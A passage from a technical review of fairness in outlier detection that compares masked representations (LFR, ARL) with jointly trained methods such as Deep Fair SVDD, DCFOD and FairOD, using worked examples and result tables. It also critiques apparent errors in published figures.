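| Masked autoencoder's error | Yes | 0.36 | 0.36 | 5.76 | 5.76 | No |
| Second detector, on Z or decoded data | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Second detector, on Z or decoded data | Yes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
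| Error, decoder given the group | No | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Error, decoder given the group | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

When outliers are scored by the masked autoencoder's own error, ordinary members of the minority always score higher than outliers from the majority. Those outliers would all fall well below the cutoff for a 5 per cent quota.

A second detector treats the groups equally, as the parity proof requires, because it does not use the original features. But it can find an outlier only if the encoder has kept what makes that person unusual. Reconstruction error, by contrast, reveals an outlier only if the code has lost that information. An encoder that works well for one score may therefore work badly for the other, and without labels it is hard to tell which kind of encoder training has produced.

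In LFR, a record can have a large reconstruction error but look ordinary in Z. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 2 and there are no feature weights. A person with the value 2 has a membership of 0.982 in the prototype at 2. An extreme record with the value 10 has a membership of almost exactly 1, because membership depends on how much closer a record is to one prototype than to the other. The extreme record's reconstruction error is 64, so it would be easy to find by that measure. But in Z it differs from the person at 2 by only 0.018, so a second detector would probably miss it. Decoding doesn't help, because the extreme record is reconstructed as 2.00 and the ordinary one as 1.96.

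Running the second detector on decoded data keeps the original columns, so an investigator can read the results more easily. However, the decoder can magnify leaks. If the encoder shrinks group values of 0 and 3 to 0 and 0.003, the groups are nearly identical in Z, but a decoder trained to copy the data will multiply by 1,000 and restore the full difference. Rescaling Z before the second detector uses it would have the same effect.

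*Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* also runs a second detector on Z. Its encoder hides a different attribute, which of two data sources a record came from, and a separate autoencoder then scores the representations.

Giving the decoder the group as an input removes the conflict. The copies no longer need the same distribution in both groups, so the lower bound on the error no longer applies. In the example, the decoder can output 0 for the majority and 3 for the minority even if Z is the same for everyone. The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues has this structure, and *FairContrast* (2025) uses another conditional variational autoencoder, CVIB, as a baseline for representations that do not depend on S. The scores may still differ between groups, because one group may be harder to copy even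 with this input.

The main drawback is legal, because the detector needs a new person's group to compute their error. Shekhar and colleagues rule this out for the same reason they reject separate rankings for each group. A compromise is to give the decoder S only during training, then discard the decoder and run a second detector on Z. This works without S at decision time as long as the encoder doesn't take S as an input. The original LFR doesn't meet this condition because it uses different feature weights for each group.

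Researchers have also changed the structure of the code. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents DECAF-GAD, which detects anomalies in networks of accounts or people. Its loss combines reconstruction with two other terms. One is for disentanglement, which separates different kinds of information in the code. The other is for counterfactual fairness, meaning a result should stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. The paper reports that DECAF-GAD consistently improved fairness while keeping detection performance competitive.

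### Why an adversary can miss the highest scores

A second detector is guaranteed to flag both groups at equal rates only if Z has exactly the same distribution in each. In practice, engineers judge whether the distributions match by the adversary's average loss over everyone, but the flag rates under a 5 per cent quota depend on only one person in twenty.

Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of the population but 40 per cent of the people flagged for having the top 5 per cent of scores. The flagged minority members are then 2 per cent of the population, or 10 per cent of the minority, while the flagged majority members are 3 per cent of the population, or 3.75 per cent of the majority. An ordinary member of the minority may therefore be investigated far more often than an ordinary member of the majority.

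Now suppose the other 95 per cent of scores reveal nothing more about the group. An adversary that ignores the scores predicts a 20 per cent chance of minority membership for everyone, and its loss is:

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.500

The best adversary predicts 40 per cent for people in the top 5 per cent and 18.9 per cent for everyone else. Its loss among the top scorers is 0.673, because their groups are harder to guess, and among the rest it is 0.485. The average is:

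0.05 × 0.673 + 0.95 × 0.485 = 0.495

A large difference in flag rates has changed the loss by about 1 per cent. In a random batch of 100 people, the only sign of it would be an average of two minority members among the top five instead of one, which random variation could easily hide. Even if every flag went to the minority, so that 25 per cent of them were flagged and no one else was, the best adversary's loss would fall only to 0.414.

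The adversary's accuracy is even less informative, since it stays at the majority rate of 80 per cent. With dampening, δ would then be 0 and the encoder would stop responding to the adversary. LAFTR's score, which weights the groups equally, would be 0.0625, the same as the gap in flag rates. This shows the disparity more clearly, but it still looks small given that the minority's flag rate is 2.7 times the majority's. The reliable check is to compute the flag rates at the threshold the detector will use.

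### When reconstruction error is a poor outlier score

Reconstruction error is still a standard outlier score, and *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents it as one of the field's basic approaches. But research from 2025 and 2026 has found many cases where it fails even without a fairness constraint.

Bouman and Heskes, whose proof for linear autoencoders appeared earlier, find that non-linear autoencoders can fail in two regions. Beyond the edge of the training data, no further ReLU units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can reconstruct some extreme records well. Errors can also be low between two clusters of normal data. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 0s and 1s, then used its decoder to construct an image that mixed features of both. The image's error was 0.022, while the lowest error of any training image was 1.61.

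Masking can create such a blind spot by design. In the example with values 0 and 3, a record with the value 0.6 is unlike anyone in either group, but the masked autoencoder copies it perfectly and so gives it the lowest possible score.

These failures depended on the random starting point and the choice of digits. Bouman and Heskes conclude that without labels, users cannot accurately judge whether a detector will fail on future data. They recommend searching the code space for points that decode into strange records with low errors.

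Simple outliers can also go undetected. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Blurred images contain less detail and are easier to reconstruct, so the strongest blur cut the reconstruction error to roughly a ninth of its level on sharp images. The average AUC over seven blur tests was 0.13, far worse than chance, because the detector ranked the blurred images as more normal than the sharp ones.

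The remedy is to train on artificially damaged copies of normal records. The loss pulls each reconstruction towards the clean original and pushes it away from the damaged version. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder, this raised the average AUC from 0.44 to 0.95 on rain and from 0.30 to 0.97 on underwater images, neither of which appeared in training.

The fairness problem is closer to the opposite fault described earlier, in which an autoencoder loses details specific to one kind of normal record. A masked encoder is designed to remove whatever distinguishes the groups, so ordinary minority records get high reconstruction errors.

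A more principled fix is to train the autoencoder so that rarer records get higher errors. The CMS Collaboration (2025) did this in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, as part of a search for new particles at CERN, where an ordinary autoencoder failed because it also reconstructed the unusual particle jets well. A normalized autoencoder treats exp(−error) as proportional to a record's probability. Training draws artificial records from that distribution and raises their errors while lowering those of real records, which prevents low errors in regions without real data. The collaboration's version directly minimises the Wasserstein distance between the artificial and real records. It trained stably and detected a wide range of simulated signals.

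A score that measures rarity accurately can still be unfair when applied to groups of people. If an 80 per cent majority and a 20 per cent minority have equally spread, well-separated features, a typical minority record is a quarter as probable as a typical majority record. Its error in a perfect normalized autoencoder would be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Better density estimates therefore catch outliers that would otherwise be missed, but minority records still tend to look more unusual than majority records.

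Some detectors don't use reconstruction. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, passed records through an untrained neural network with random weights. They scored each record by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average normal record after adjusting for the spread and correlation of the features. Using only normal records as a reference, the method had an average AUC of 0.864 over 47 tabular datasets, the highest of the methods compared.

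A detector of this kind could serve as the second detector on a masked representation. On unmasked data, it would face the same problem as an autoencoder. In the example with values 0 and 3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The Mahalanobis distance on the original feature is therefore 0.5 for the majority and 2 for the minority. The squared distances differ by a factor of 16, as do the masked autoencoder's errors.

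## How well do outlier detectors work on masked representations?

Only one published experiment appears to have run an outlier detector on the output of LFR and ARL. Shekhar and colleagues ran it in 2021 to compare both methods with FairOD, their fairness-aware autoencoder. ARL usually brought the groups' flag rates closer together but made outliers harder to find. The figures for LFR are too doubtful to support a conclusion.

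### Six datasets with equal base rates

| Dataset | Records | Features | Outliers | Minority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25,262 | 11 | People earning over $50,000 | Women |
| Credit | 24,593 | 1,549 | Customers behind on payments | People aged 25 or under |
| Tweets | 3,982 | 10,000 | Abusive messages | Messages in African-American dialect |
| Ads | 1,682 | 1,558 | Images that are advertisements | Chosen at random |
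| Synth1 | 2,400 | 2 | Simulated | Simulated |
| Synth2 | 2,400 | 2 | Simulated | Simulated |

The researchers deleted records from the real datasets until the majority was four times the size of the minority and 5 per cent of the records were outliers. The synthetic datasets have 2,000 majority and 400 minority records, also with 5 per cent outliers. A language model assigned the dialects in Tweets. Ads contains no information about people, so the researchers assigned each record to a group at random.

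The outlier share is about the same in both groups, so a perfect detector would satisfy statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds together. Parity doesn't require any loss of accuracy. But the real outliers are rare classes from classification datasets. A high earner doesn't necessarily have an unusual record, and the base detector ranks the outliers in Adult and Tweets poorly.

Synth1 is the easiest dataset to interpret. Its first feature has a different average in each group but does not help identify outliers. Its second feature separates outliers from normal records in the same way for both groups. An encoder that dropped the first feature and kept the second would hide the group and still let a detector find most of the outliers.

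The base detector is an autoencoder trained on the output of LFR or ARL, the second-detector arrangement from the previous section. It has two hidden layers, each with two nodes for datasets of up to 100 features and eight for larger ones. On the synthetic data, the code is therefore no shorter than the record, so an autoencoder could in principle copy every record, including outliers.

### Flag rates and detection

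In each cell below, the majority's figure comes first and the minority's second. AP is average precision, which would be about 0.05 for a random ranking.

| Dataset | Detector input or method | Flag rate (%) | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth1 | Original data (base) | 2.6 / 12.8 | 0.959 / 0.917 | 0.882 / 0.585 |
| | LFR | 3.3 / 13.5 | 0.979 / 0.917 | 0.882 / 0.585 |
| | ARL | 5.2 / 4.0 | 0.979 / 0.557 | 0.886 / 0.184 |
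| | FairOD | 5.0 / 5.0 | 0.967 / 0.963 | 0.817 / 0.756 |
| Adult | Original data (base) | 3.6 / 4.3 | 0.634 / 0.645 | 0.111 / 0.090 |
| | LFR | 5.2 / 3.9 | 0.632 / 0.635 | 0.130 / 0.114 |
| | ARL | 5.1 / 4.4 | 0.595 / 0.601 | 0.099 / 0.085 |
| | FairOD | 5.0 / 5.1 | 0.637 / 0.640 | 0.109 / 0.091 |
| Credit | Original data (base) | 4.5 / 6.4 | 0.738 / 0.751 | 0.194 / 0.158 |
| | LFR | 4.7 / 6.6 | 0.738 / 0.751 | 0.194 / 0.158 |
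| | ARL | 4.7 / 6.5 | 0.724 / 0.726 | 0.140 / 0.105 |
| | FairOD | 4.7 / 6.6 | 0.737 / 0.749 | 0.213 / 0.173 |
| Tweets | Original data (base) | 3.7 / 10.2 | 0.574 / 0.548 | 0.061 / 0.054 |
| | LFR | 4.8 / 5.7 | 0.558 / 0.582 | 0.047 / 0.033 |
| | ARL | 4.8 / 5.6 | 0.491 / 0.515 | 0.050 / 0.044 |
| | FairOD | 4.9 / 5.3 | 0.569 / 0.570 | 0.062 / 0.062 |

On Synth1, the base detector flags the minority almost five times as often as the majority. ARL greatly reduces that difference and slightly reverses it, but the minority's AUC falls from 0.917 to 0.557. With about 20 outliers among the 400 minority records, an AUC near chance has a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.557 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though the fall is far too large to be noise. The minority's AP of 0.184 is above what a random ranking would give, so a few outliers probably remain near the top of the ranking.

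The loss on Synth1 was avoidable. The experiment also tested the feature repair of Feldman and colleagues, which brought the flag rates closer together, at 4.5 per cent for the majority and 7.8 per cent for the minority. It kept the minority's AUC at 0.914 and raised its AP from 0.585 to 0.753.

The Adult dataset leaves little room for improvement because the base detector's lower group flag rate is already 83 per cent of the higher one. ARL raises this ratio to 88 per cent but lowers the AUC for both groups by about 0.04. LFR reduces the ratio to 76 per cent, and the majority now has the higher flag rate.

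None of the methods achieves parity on Credit. FairOD flags 4.7 per cent of the majority and 6.6 per cent of the minority, about the same ratio as the base detector's. ARL comes closest to parity by a small margin, but its AP is about 30 per cent lower than the base detector's in both groups.

On Tweets, both masked methods bring the flag rates much closer together. However, ARL's AUCs of 0.491 and 0.515 are close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The base detector was hardly better than random, so the Tweets results are weak evidence about whether masking can preserve a useful detector.

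The groups in Ads are random, so there is no group information to hide, and the base detector already flags them at similar rates, 2.9 and 3.2 per cent. Any change in detection must therefore come from re-encoding the data or from chance. With ARL, AUC falls from 0.708 to 0.657 in one group and from 0.723 to 0.649 in the other, while AP falls from 0.256 to 0.089 and from 0.212 to 0.053. The encoder apparently lost much of the information that made advertisements stand out.

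The base detector also flags fewer records than the other methods on most datasets. For example, it flags 2.9 per cent of Ads and 3.7 per cent of Adult, while the other methods flag about 5 per cent. Part of any change in the ratio of flag rates may therefore come from the different cut-off.

### Errors in the published figures

Several of the published figures look like reporting errors. On five of the six datasets, LFR's flag rates, AUCs and APs equal those of another method, reweighting, to every printed digit. On the sixth, Ads, the flag rates and AUCs match and only the APs differ. Reweighting gives some records more influence during training but leaves their features unchanged, whereas LFR replaces the features with a new representation. Two such different methods could not agree by chance on all six figures for each of five datasets.

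On Credit, LFR has the same AUCs and APs as the base detector and feature repair. Yet the paper reports different group fidelity for these methods, so their rankings differ. On Ads, the majority's group fidelity is 0.8236 for reweighting, 0.7236 for LFR and 0.6236 for repair. The minority's figures are also exactly 0.1 apart.

ARL has a similar problem. Its flag rates, APs and majority AUC (0.9786) are the same on Synth1 and Synth2, and its minority AUCs (0.5565 and 0.5165) differ by one digit. A majority AUC of 0.9786 is plausible for Synth1, where the base detector's is 0.959, but surprising for Synth2, where the base detector's is only 0.615. Perhaps someone copied the Synth1 row into the Synth2 table. If so, the Synth1 result is unaffected, but only the original code or a rerun could confirm the copying error.

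One pair of figures for LFR is mathematically impossible under the stated set-up. The minority in Tweets has about 796 messages, 40 of them abusive. If the i-th abusive message is at position pᵢ in the ranking, then:

AP = (1/40) Σ (i / pᵢ) ≥ (Σ √i)² / (40 Σ pᵢ)

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An AUC of 0.582 fixes the sum of the outliers' positions at about 13,460, so the AP must be at least about 0.055, but the table lists 0.033. The AP of 0.0005 printed for a simplified version of FairOD on Ads is also impossible, because even a ranking that put every outlier last would score about 0.025.

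The paper's summary of the fairness results doesn't match the table either. The claimed improvements for FairOD are ninefold over the base detector and fivefold over the nearest competitor. The paper defines fairness as the lower flag rate divided by the higher one. Averaged over the six datasets, the ratios calculated from the table are 0.57 for the base detector, 0.60 for LFR, 0.83 for ARL and 0.93 for FairOD. By this measure, FairOD is about 1.6 times as fair as the base detector and 1.1 times as fair as ARL.

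The LFR rows therefore can't be used as evidence. ARL's results on Adult, Credit, Tweets and Ads don't duplicate those in another row, so they deserve more weight, but the table gives single values and doesn't estimate how much they vary between training runs.

### How the researchers tuned the methods

Each method has settings that control how strongly it pursues fairness, and the researchers tried these values:

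| Method | Settings tried | Rule for choosing among them |
|---|---|---|
| LFR | Az = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.9, with Ax = 1 − Az | Closest flag rates |
| ARL | λ = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.9 | Closest flag rates |
| FairOD | α = 0.01, 0.5 or 0.9, combined with γ = 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | Best balance of flag rates and group fidelity |

The rule for choosing λ for LFR and ARL ignores detection. If one value of λ gave flag rates of 5.2 and 4.0 per cent with a useless ranking, and another gave 5.5 and 3.5 per cent with a good one, the researchers would report the first. Shekhar and colleagues justify the rule by saying that these methods aim only for parity. But group fidelity needs no labels, so they could have used FairOD's selection rule for every method.

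The comparison of group fidelity favours FairOD, because FairOD's loss includes a term for group fidelity and the researchers also used group fidelity to choose FairOD's settings. Fidelity measures agreement with a base detector whose own AUC is only about 0.64, so high fidelity doesn't necessarily mean good detection. On Adult, ARL's fidelity is 0.91 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority, but its AUC is 0.60 for both groups.

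The LFR grid may have been too narrow for the encoder to hide anything. In the earlier four-person example, Az had to be about twice Ax before training favored parity over reconstruction. For 2,400 similar people, the ratio would have to be about 1,200, but the largest in the grid is 9. This problem would not arise in an implementation that averages the reconstruction error instead of summing it.

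The paper doesn't measure whether an attacker could recover the group from the output of LFR or ARL. So when flag rates stay unequal, as on Credit, we can't tell whether the encoder failed to hide the group or the detector magnified a small remaining difference.

### Two objections to masking

Shekhar and colleagues argue that masking methods target only parity and so permit laziness. ARL clearly shows this on Synth1, where its flag rates are similar across groups but its detection in the minority is close to random. The other datasets don't show this pattern. On Adult, Credit and Ads, ARL's AUCs for the two groups are within 0.01 of each other, so both groups lose accuracy together. Feature repair also targets only parity, yet it worked well for the minority on Synth1, so targeting parity alone doesn't always lead to laziness.

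Shekhar and colleagues also object that masked representations are learned without regard to the detection task. In their conference slides, they call masking "an isolated/detached step". The ARL results fit this objection better. ARL's AUC and AP are below the base detector's in both groups on all four real datasets, and they fall even on Ads, where there is no group information to remove.

But the experiment can't show that the separation is the cause. The base detector also trains without outlier labels, so it has hardly more information about what counts as fraud or abuse. And FairOD differs from ARL in several ways: it trains in one stage, replaces the adversary with a fixed penalty, copies the base detector's ranking within each group and uses a different selection rule. Isolating the effect would require training the same adversarial autoencoder twice, once with its own reconstruction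 error as the score and once with a separate detector on its output. If the LFR rows were correct, they would count against the objection, because LFR's AUC matches or exceeds the base detector's in nine of the twelve groups.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the LFR and ARL comparison. Later papers on fair detectors tend to compare their methods with one another's. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a clustering method, an adversarial version of deep SVDD, and FairOD as fair baselines. *Fairness-Aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* builds the masking into the detector by mapping every group's data to a common target distribution.

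The later method most similar to ARL on tabular data is CFAD, from *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). CFAD first generates a counterfactual record for each person, estimating what their data would look like if they belonged to the other group. It then trains an autoencoder against an adversary trained to distinguish the codes of real records from those of counterfactual ones. The outlier score is the autoencoder's own reconstruction error.

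On Adult, an ordinary autoencoder gave 59 per cent of people a different flag from their counterfactual version. CFAD reduced this share to 6 per cent, but the AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.589. On COMPAS, the share fell from 41 to 5 per cent and the AUC from 0.616 to 0.596. The loss of accuracy on Adult is similar to ARL's. The fairness figures depend on how realistic the generated counterfactuals are, and the paper doesn't compare the groups' flag rates.

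The same experiments included FairOD. On Adult, its AUC was 0.621, slightly below the ordinary autoencoder's 0.640, but its AP was 0.222, compared with the autoencoder's 0.349. In the 2021 experiment, FairOD roughly matched the base detector on both measures. The 2023 set-up was different because its detectors trained only on normal records and about a sixth of the test records were outliers.

Other researchers have tested masked inputs on networks of people. Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, collected data on 9,892 Reddit users and 47,712 Twitter users. The protected attribute is political leaning, and the outliers are users who share more links to misinformation than to real news. One masking method they tried, FairWalk, represents each user by random walks through the network that visit the minority group more often than ordinary walks would. Chang,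 Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement*, repeated the Reddit test with the same four detectors and obtained very similar results:

| Detector | AUC, original data | AUC, FairWalk | Flag-rate gap, original data | Flag-rate gap, FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 0.608 | 0.513 | 13.2 points | 2.5 points |
| CONAD | 0.608 | 0.513 | 13.3 points | 2.5 points |
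| CoLA | 0.452 | 0.511 | 5.0 points | 0.7 points |
| VGOD | 0.720 | 0.671 | 42.5 points | 32.0 points |

The three detectors with small gaps after masking are close to chance, as ARL was on Tweets. VGOD still detects misinformation to some extent, but its gap is 32 points. Two things besides masking could explain FairWalk's effect on accuracy. Its representations replace the features taken from users' posts, so the detectors lose that information whether or not it reveals political leaning. On Reddit, the outlier label also has a 0.80 correlation with political leaning, so parity conflicts with accurate detection there, unlike in the 2021 datasets.

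Results conflict for another method, EDITS, which changes both the links and the users' features to bring the groups closer together. Neo and colleagues combined it with DOMINANT on the Twitter data and got an AUC of 0.704 and a flag-rate gap of 28.9 points. Chang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.538 and a gap of 2.6 points for the same combination and dataset. The results of a single experiment with a masking method, including the one on LFR and ARL, may therefore depend heavily on implementation and tuning.

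Chang and colleagues also tested how much a masked encoder achieves by itself when the score is a reconstruction error. Their method, DEFEND, trains an encoder to put information about the protected attribute in a separate part of the code. It then freezes the encoder and trains a new decoder to rebuild the users' original features without access to their true group information. The full method also penalises correlation between the reconstruction error and the predicted protected attribute. Credit here is a credit-default dataset of 30,000 people, with age as the protected attribute:

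| Dataset | AUC, no penalty | Flag-rate gap, no penalty | AUC, with penalty | Flag-rate gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.645 | 14.0 points | 0.607 | 0.9 points |
| Twitter | 0.876 | 15.9 points | 0.756 | 0.7 points |
| Credit | 0.672 | 18.4 points | 0.554 | 1.8 points |

Without the penalty, the masked encoder left gaps of 14 to 18 points. A version without the separated code had similar gaps of 14 to 19 points. This fits the argument in the previous section that hiding the group in Z doesn't hide it in the reconstruction error.

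## Does it help to train for fairness and detection together?

Masking the data before running a detector often made outliers harder to find. Several methods instead train one model for both fairness and detection. They differ mainly in whether they equalise the groups' embeddings, from which the detector computes its scores, or the scores themselves.

### An adversary inside the detector

Zhang and Davidson added an adversary to deep SVDD, the network that maps normal records close to a fixed centre c. Their method, Deep Fair SVDD, trains only on records known to be normal, and it needs the group of each one. If f(x) is a person's embedding and ŝ is the adversary's probability that the person belongs to group 1, the two losses for M training records are:

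L_SVDD = (1/M) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + (α/2) Σ ‖θ‖²

L_D = −(1/M) Σ [sᵢ ln ŝᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − ŝᵢ)]

The α term is a small penalty on the size of the encoder's weights θ. Training has three steps:

1. Train the encoder alone to minimise L_SVDD.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary to minimise L_D.
3. For each batch of records, update the adversary to lower L_D, then update the encoder to lower L_SVDD − λL_D.

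The outlier score, the squared distance ‖f(x) − c‖², depends only on the embedding, so if the embedding has the same distribution in both groups, their flag rates are equal at every threshold. The same guarantee doesn't hold for a masked autoencoder's reconstruction error. In the earlier example with the majority at 0 and the minority at 3, an encoder that leaves these values unchanged, with c at their average of 0.6, gives scores of 0.36 and 5.76. Hiding the group makes these scores equal by moving both values to the same point, whereas in the autoencoder, hiding the group produced that same 16-fold difference.

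Neither the detection loss nor the adversarial loss prevents the encoder from collapsing. If it maps every record to the same embedding c, every distance to c is 0 and no adversary can do better than guess the protected attribute. Both main terms therefore favour this solution, even though it can't detect outliers. An autoencoder's reconstruction loss would penalise it.

The published models did not collapse. The table compares them with ordinary deep SVDD on the four datasets that Zhang and Davidson used earlier to test balanced training:

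| Dataset | Flags per group, deep SVDD | Flags per group, Deep Fair SVDD | Flags in common | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 198 and 336 | 263 and 271 | 78% | 1.0, rising to 8.5 |
| CelebA | 854 and 1,146 | 980 and 1,020 | 70% | 285, rising to 1,703 |
| MNIST-Invert | 743 and 1,041 | 832 and 952 | 81% | 26, rising to 168 |
| MNIST-USPS | 186 and 137 | 164 and 159 | 82% | 13, rising to 232 |

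With joint training, the lower group's flag rate was more than 80 per cent of the higher group's on all four datasets. The AUC was slightly lower than deep SVDD's on three of them and slightly higher on CelebA. Raising λ from 0.01 to 100 made the flag rates more equal on every dataset and generally lowered the AUC, except on CelebA, where both improved. Zhang and Davidson point out that the CelebA test set has equal numbers of men and women among both the normal and the abnormal faces. Sex therefore carries no information about the label, and removing it can help. The main drawback was that training took 6 to 18 times as long.

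The threshold behind these flag rates was, unusually, based on the known number of anomalies in the test set, so the detectors flagged 45 to 50 per cent of all records. The rates are therefore weak evidence of whether flag rates would be equal at the top of the ranking, which is what an insurer that audits 5 per cent of claims needs.

Zhang and Davidson also checked whether the fair model had simply added flags at random. Many of the digits that only the fair model flagged were true anomalies or oddly written, so it had not. They checked only a small sample by eye, and the paper gives no AUC for each group.

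### Clusters instead of a single centre

A single centre suits data in which all normal records are alike. DCFOD, the method of Song and colleagues, uses ten cluster centres and measures how far each person lies from the nearest one. It has an encoder, a decoder and an adversary, and it trains on all records, outliers included. The encoder, decoder and cluster centres minimise:

αL_s + L_r − βL_f

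L_s is the reconstruction error, which guards against collapse. L_f is the adversary's log loss. L_r makes the clusters more distinct. As in LFR, each person has a membership in every cluster, which is larger for nearer centres. L_r moves these memberships towards a target in which the large ones are larger and the small ones smaller.

A person's outlier score o is their distance from the nearest cluster centre divided by the distance from that centre to the cluster's furthest member. A person 2 units from the centre scores 1 if the furthest member is also 2 units away, while a person 5 units from the centre scores 0.5 if the furthest member is 10 units away. This scaling can protect a group whose normal members vary widely, if they have their own cluster. But it also gives at least one member of every cluster the maximum score of 1, even if the cluster contains no outliers.

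All three losses give each person a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−oⱼ)

The weights reduce the influence of likely outliers on the encoder and the clusters. In the researchers' tests on three of the eight datasets, the AUC was on average 46 per cent higher with the weights than without them.

The weights also apply to the adversary's loss. According to the paper, this is meant to increase the focus on potential outliers when removing group information, but the formula reduces that focus. In one batch of 64 people, likely outliers had weights of about 0.008 and normal people about 0.02. With those weights, the 5 per cent of people with the highest scores would contribute only about 2 per cent of the weight in the adversary's loss. As shown earlier, an adversary can easily miss a difference between groups that is confined to the highest scores, and this weighting makes such a difference even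 easier to miss.

Song and colleagues trained the same model with and without the adversary, 20 times each. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group AUC:

| Dataset | AUC, no adversary | AUC, with adversary | Gap, no adversary | Gap, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student grades | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Autism screening | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Obesity | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
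| Credit default | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| German | 0.558 | 0.559 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| Drug use | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Adult | 0.487 | 0.592 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Census income | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

The average detection AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.72, mostly because of Adult, the dataset where results also varied most between runs. The paper reports that the adversary shrank the gap by 30 per cent on average, but that figure covers only four datasets (obesity, German, drug use and census income). The average reduction over all eight is 23 per cent.

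On four of the eight datasets, the AUC with the adversary was below 0.6, so a small gap there is weak evidence that training for both helps. The evidence is stronger on census income, where the gap fell by 0.022 and the AUC fell by 0.005.

The adversary had even less room to improve flag rates. On credit default, Adult and census income, the mix of groups among the top-scoring people almost matched the mix in the whole dataset even without the adversary. The experiment doesn't show why the clustering model was already close to parity.

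### Penalising the score directly

FairOD has no adversary and does not try to hide the group in the embedding. Shekhar and colleagues start from an ordinary autoencoder whose reconstruction error is the outlier score, and add two penalties to its loss:

L = αL_BASE + (1 − α)L_SP + γL_GF

L_BASE is the total reconstruction error. L_SP is the absolute correlation between the outlier score and group membership, S. L_GF is low when the model keeps the base detector's ranking within each group. Only the two penalties, L_SP and L_GF, use S, so the finished detector can score a new person without it. Both penalties could be added to other detectors trained with gradients, including deep SVDD.

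For two groups, a correlation of zero means only that their average scores are equal. As with LFR's predictions, equal averages do not ensure that the same share of each group scores above a threshold. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee independence, but found that it worked well and trained stably. In their tests, it failed only on Credit.

L_GF is based on group fidelity, described earlier, which depends on each person's rank. A rank is a count of the people who score at least as high, and it stays constant until two people swap places, so it provides no gradient for training. FairOD replaces each yes-or-no comparison in the count with a smooth function of the difference between two scores. The function is close to 0.5 when the scores are nearly equal and approaches 0 or 1 as they move apart. The formula printed in the paper has the sign of this function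 reversed, so implementing it as written would reward the model for reversing each group's ranking.

To see what the ranking term contributes, the researchers trained a version without it. In each cell the majority's figure comes first:

| Dataset | Version | Flag rate (%) | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth1 | Full FairOD | 5.0 / 5.0 | 0.967 / 0.963 | 0.817 / 0.756 |
| | No ranking term | 5.0 / 5.3 | 0.902 / 0.871 | 0.599 / 0.521 |
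| Adult | Full FairOD | 5.0 / 5.1 | 0.637 / 0.640 | 0.109 / 0.091 |
| | No ranking term | 5.1 / 4.0 | 0.643 / 0.631 | 0.121 / 0.105 |
| Credit | Full FairOD | 4.7 / 6.6 | 0.737 / 0.749 | 0.213 / 0.173 |
| | No ranking term | 4.8 / 6.2 | 0.728 / 0.739 | 0.125 / 0.103 |
| Tweets | Full FairOD | 4.9 / 5.3 | 0.569 / 0.570 | 0.062 / 0.062 |
| | No ranking term | 3.3 / 11.7 | 0.509 / 0.424 | 0.057 / 0.043 |

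The ranking term clearly improved detection on Synth1 and the top of the ranking on Credit. On Adult, AP was slightly higher without it. Shekhar and colleagues introduced the term to prevent laziness, in which a detector neglects one group, but dropping it on Synth1 worsened detection for both groups by similar amounts. On Tweets, dropping it also made parity much worse, although a separate term is responsible for parity. These are single values from the table with the errors described earlier, so the smaller differences may mean little.

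A third version preserved the correlation with the base detector's scores over each whole group, instead of concentrating on the top of the ranking. Shekhar and colleagues judged it worse than FairOD on every dataset, based on flag rates and group fidelity. Group fidelity measures how closely a detector follows the base detector's ranking, not how well it finds the true outliers. But on Adult, Tweets and Ads, the third version's AP was higher than FairOD's in both groups.

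FairOD did less well when other researchers ran it. In Song and colleagues' test on eight datasets, FairOD and an ordinary autoencoder both had an average AUC of 0.61, well below DCFOD's 0.72. FairOD's average gap between groups was 0.042, about half the autoencoder's 0.085 but larger than DCFOD's 0.026. Its AUC also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21 on autism screening, compared with 0.03 for DCFOD. On obesity, its average AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.72 for the autoencoder.

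The comparison probably favours DCFOD. Song and colleagues wrote their own implementation of FairOD and used the settings from the FairOD paper. They justified DCFOD's default values of α and β with AUCs calculated from the true labels of some of the same datasets, which an organisation without labels could not do.

### Correcting distances with each person's group

FairLOF is older and does not train a model. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) introduced it as an adaptation of LOF, the density-based detector described earlier. If people in the same group tend to have similar features, members of a small group have few people like them nearby. Their nearest neighbours are therefore further away, so LOF flags them more often.

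FairLOF shortens the distance from each person to their k-th nearest neighbour:

corrected distance = distance × (1 − λ·W·D·V)

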